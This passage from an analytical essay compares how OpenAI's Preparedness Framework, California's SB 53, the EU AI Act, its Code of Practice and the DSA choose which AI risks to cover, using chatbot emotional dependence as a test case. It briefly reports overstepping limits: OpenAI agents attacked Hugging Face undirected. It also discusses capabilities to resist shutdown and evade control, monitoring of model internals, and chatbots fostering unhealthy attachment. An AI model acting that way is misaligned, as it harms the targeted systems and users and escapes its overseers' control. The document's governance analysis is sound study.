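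These models don't sort risks by mechanism, but each mechanism suggests the link where action would be most direct. For an amplified hazard, that link is usually the step from use to initial harm. Banks, police forces and security staff already work there, and their defences can stop an attack whether or not the attacker had help from AI. If AI removes the main obstacle to a very severe attack, as with the worms, restricting the capability may also be justified.

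Diffusion is the most direct link in an exposure-driven risk, because the number of users determines the harm. A developer can release a product in stages, so that a fault harms fewer people before someone notices it. Once everyone uses the product, defence would mean protecting millions of people one by one.

New hazards from agents require action during both development and use. Developers can train agents to stop when they are refused, and the organisations that run them can limit which systems they can reach. Bernardi and colleagues also count the threat of punishment as an avoidance measure, but for agents the threat has to target the company that develops or runs them.

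## How laws and company safety frameworks choose which risks to cover

Threat models help only with harms that someone has decided to examine. AI companies and legislators make that decision when they write rules about which risks developers must test for and when developers must add safeguards or stop. These rules are more reliable evidence of priorities than surveys are, because following them costs money and delays products.

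Laws and company safety frameworks select risks by how new, severe and sudden the harm would be, and by how many people it could reach. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a useful case for comparing them because it builds up slowly and affects many people without any single disaster.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards a model then needs. OpenAI pays closest attention to its "Tracked Categories", which have to create a risk that meets five criteria:

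1. **Plausible:** someone can describe how the most advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can closely track the capability behind the harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
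5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the process has begun.

Three categories passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's definition of "net new" covers much more than new hazards. An outcome qualifies if it was previously impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Suppose that 1,000 specialists could make a certain toxin in 2021, and that AI now enables 100,000 people with basic scientific training to make it. Poisoning with this toxin would count as net new, even though the toxin is old, because different people can now carry it out. Most amplified hazards could pass this test if the amplification were large enough, so the other four criteria exclude more of them than this one does.

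The 2021 date also gives OpenAI a fixed baseline for the marginal risk of its models, so a series of small improvements is counted together. A separate clause partly restores a moving baseline by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition offers little protection if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

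### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI divides each tracked category into two levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while "Critical" capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new way of causing it "with no ready precedent". This is close to the distinction between amplified and new hazards.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
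| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
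| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Anthropic draws a similar line for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold concerns non-novel weapons and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones.

OpenAI's dividing line is less clear than its definitions suggest. A model that produced an already regulated virus from start to finish would count as Critical. The virus has a precedent, but producing it without human work would be new. OpenAI is therefore classifying partly by the event and partly by its source, and the same ambiguity makes break-ins by AI agents hard to classify.

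Under the framework, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense for new hazards that can arise without customers using the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so safeguards that began at release would have come too late.

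### What the criteria leave out

Some risks that failed the test are at least as alarming as those that passed. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked group and into its "Research Categories", which it studies but doesn't test for in the same way. It gives two reasons, neither of which implies that the harm would be small. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk by itself, and there are physical obstacles, such as getting hold of fissile material.

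The research group also includes an AI agent's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and its ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI considered its threat models for these capabilities too immature. Fifteen months later, its agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

The criteria therefore conflict for new hazards. An unprecedented harm easily meets the novelty criterion, but there are no past cases from which to build a threat model or design a reliable test. A company that waits until it can measure such a hazard may learn about it from the first incident. OpenAI reduced this problem by attaching requirements to some research categories. For example, if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category and can also act for long periods without direction, the framework requires a report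 on safeguards against misalignment.

Persuasion, which the first version of the framework had tracked, was the most disputed omission. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations.

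*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but rejects this as a reason to stop tracking it. The first version of the framework defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A labelling law would do little against a model that could do that. The essay also reports a response from o3, an OpenAI model, that called the company's argument coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

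That recommendation seems right. Most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded some months later, which supports OpenAI's view that ordinary persuasion isn't irreversible. But an election result can stand long after voters have changed their minds. The experiments also show that researchers can measure this persuasive capability, and a research category requires much less certainty than a tracked one.

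### Changes to OpenAI's rules in 2026

OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra, a model in development, might have cyber capabilities at the framework's Critical level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised a broader approach that would build on and go beyond the framework. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and many Astra workloads were still waiting for stronger security. It had also expanded its monitoring, using automated detectors to examine the models' internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that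 the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

That considerable expense went towards addressing the risk of models acting without authorisation. The August changes cover monitoring, alignment and security during training. They add no new category of harm, but they shift attention from what a model could help a criminal do to what it might do by itself.

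In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it still described the update as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards by then, but it already had a Critical model while it was deciding what such a model needed.

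Later documents develop the new approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major training run of this kind. The company was working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

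### California's test of a single incident

A company can change its own safety framework whenever it likes, but a law binds both the company and its competitors. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The act defines this risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does.

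The harm has to be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law then lists what the model must have done:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
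- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's own, which start at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California law but not as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, therefore uses the lower figures.

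For exposure-driven risks, the words "single incident" matter more than the numbers. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in 500 separate conversations over a year, and each contributes to one death. On an ordinary reading, those are 500 incidents, all far below the threshold, while a laboratory accident that killed 51 people would exceed it.

SB 53 also has a novelty test. It excludes harm from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion therefore applies if the information is in a publicly available textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

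This exclusion works well when someone only repeats a published fact, but less well when the facts are hard to find and understand. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups of novices had the internet, but those who also had AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems. Much of the information in the models' answers may have been public somewhere. The wording leaves unclear whether an explanation adapted to one person's mistakes has a "substantially similar form" to a scattered set of research papers. The answer could determine whether the law covers the most useful help a model gives.

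### Reach in European law

The EU's rules give more weight to the number of people affected. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the models.

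A model's reach can therefore satisfy part of the definition, but the model must also have advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, using criteria that include how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

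Computing power is easy to check before release, when nobody knows how popular a model will be. But it is a poor measure of risks that grow with the number of users. A companion app with 60 million users might run on a model far below the computing threshold, while an enormous model might serve only a few research laboratories.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines based on their number of users, regardless of how sophisticated their technology is. The threshold is an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, companies that reach it have to assess the risks from their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

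A threshold like this makes sense for a recommender system because the same fault can reach everyone on the platform. But it can miss equally wide exposure when users are spread across several services. If ten companies each had 10 million users and ran nearly identical recommender systems, 100 million people would face the same fault, but no company would reach the DSA's threshold of 45 million. Regulators could identify a shared model behind the ten services using the AI Act's count of business users, but not using the DSA's count.

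### The Code of Practice

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too general to tell a developer what to test. The EU therefore had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security specifies four systemic risks that every signatory covered by the chapter has to assess. OpenAI describes them as follows:

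- **Cyber offence:** enabling large and sophisticated attacks, for example by making them easier or more damaging.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting people's behaviour, for example to interfere in elections.
- **Loss of control:** being unable to direct, change or shut down a model reliably.

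The listed risks involve different mechanisms. Cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation are mostly existing hazards that AI could amplify, though the risk from manipulation can also come from how many people it reaches. Loss of control is the clearest new hazard.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They consider where a risk could come from, such as the model's capabilities, its tendencies (for instance, to deceive) and its access to tools. They then have to develop scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could lead to harm. This procedure resembles researchers' threat modeling, but a company has to produce scenarios only for the risks it has chosen to list.

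The main dispute was over how much choice companies should have. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to the European Commission about a draft of the Code. They objected that the Code was meant to explain the Act, but the draft narrowed it by making it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The Act's own definition includes harm to rights and to society.

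The final text partly addressed the objection. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they search for systemic risks, because risks to those rights are one of the five types. But risks to rights are not among the four that signatories must always treat as systemic, so each company still judges whether a particular threat to rights is systemic.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the public summary of its plan under the Code, covers the four risks the Code specifies and no others, though the full plan may consider more. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

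OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often addresses manipulation better than testing beforehand. The argument is reasonable for influence operations, since the same paragraph can be an honest opinion or part of a coordinated deception. It is less convincing for persuasive skill, which researchers can measure in controlled experiments. When a code names a risk, the company adds it to its list but can still hold it to a looser standard than the others.

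### Emotional dependence under each rule

The table shows how each rule would probably apply if millions of people became emotionally dependent on a popular chatbot, withdrew from friends and family, and in some cases became ill. The entries are judgements, not official decisions.

| Rule | Does it cover the harm? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tracked categories | Probably not | The harm is gradual and people may be able to recover |
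| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | No | They concern only chemical and biological weapons |
| SB 53 | No | There is no single incident, and the model does nothing on the law's list |
| AI Act | Possibly | The dependence has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Code of Practice | If the company identifies it as systemic | It fits public health, but is not one of the four specified risks |
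| Digital Services Act | Only on a very large platform or search engine | A private conversation with a chatbot is probably neither |

Dependence on chatbots could meet some of OpenAI's criteria. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so dependence could plausibly do grave harm to thousands. It could also be net new, because no product in 2021 could hold intimate conversations with so many people at once. It most clearly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. That is a weaker reason to exclude it if the damage continues after people stop using the chatbot, and a teenager who spends several years without close friends may not easily make up for those years.

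The AI Act is the hardest to apply because its definition covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities, and dependence may not be one of them. People also become attached to simpler companion apps, which suggests that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, though someone could argue that only an advanced model converses well enough to make millions of people dependent. If regulators decide that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, the harm will fall outside the definition, however many people the model reaches.

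The DSA, by contrast, covers the right harm but not all the services that could cause it. It requires large services to assess risks to mental well-being, but only if they are search engines or platforms that spread content to the public. A chatbot that talks to each user in private may reach more people than many of these services and still not be covered, unless it also works as a search engine.

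OpenAI deals with emotional dependence outside its Preparedness Framework. In October 2025, when it published its estimates of users in distress, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The test checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The rules for Astra bar it from encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and from romantic roleplay with users under 18. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than the previous model on the under-18 test of emotional reliance.

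These tests are a safeguard, but they assess individual replies, so they could miss the harm when a lonely person spends six hours a day talking to a chatbot whose replies are all acceptable.

### The case for short lists

The strongest reason to keep these lists short is that crossing a threshold can require a company to stop development, and a rule that strict can't have dozens of triggers. A company that had to stop whenever a model might worsen loneliness, bias or misinformation would never release anything, or would soon start ignoring the rule. With a short list, outsiders can also check whether the company kept its commitments. And people have to prevent sudden, irreversible harms in advance, whereas a company can study users' dependence on a product while it is in use and then change the product.

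Critics reply that a harm outside the list may get attention only after it has become widespread. Emotional reliance supports their point, since OpenAI added it to its standard tests almost three years after launching ChatGPT, when the product had hundreds of millions of weekly users. People can correct a slow harm only if someone is measuring it and has a reason to act on the result. If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk, a list of sudden disasters would also leave out the damage that makes those disasters harder to survive.

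Both arguments are sound, because the first is about when to stop building a model and the second is about what to measure. A developer could keep a short list of capabilities that halt development and still set thresholds for diffuse harms, with milder consequences for crossing them. It might agree to investigate whenever the share of users showing heightened emotional attachment rose by a quarter after an update. With 800 million weekly users, a rise from 0.16 to 0.20 per cent would mean 320,000 more people a week. The developer would have to use the same detector before and after the update.
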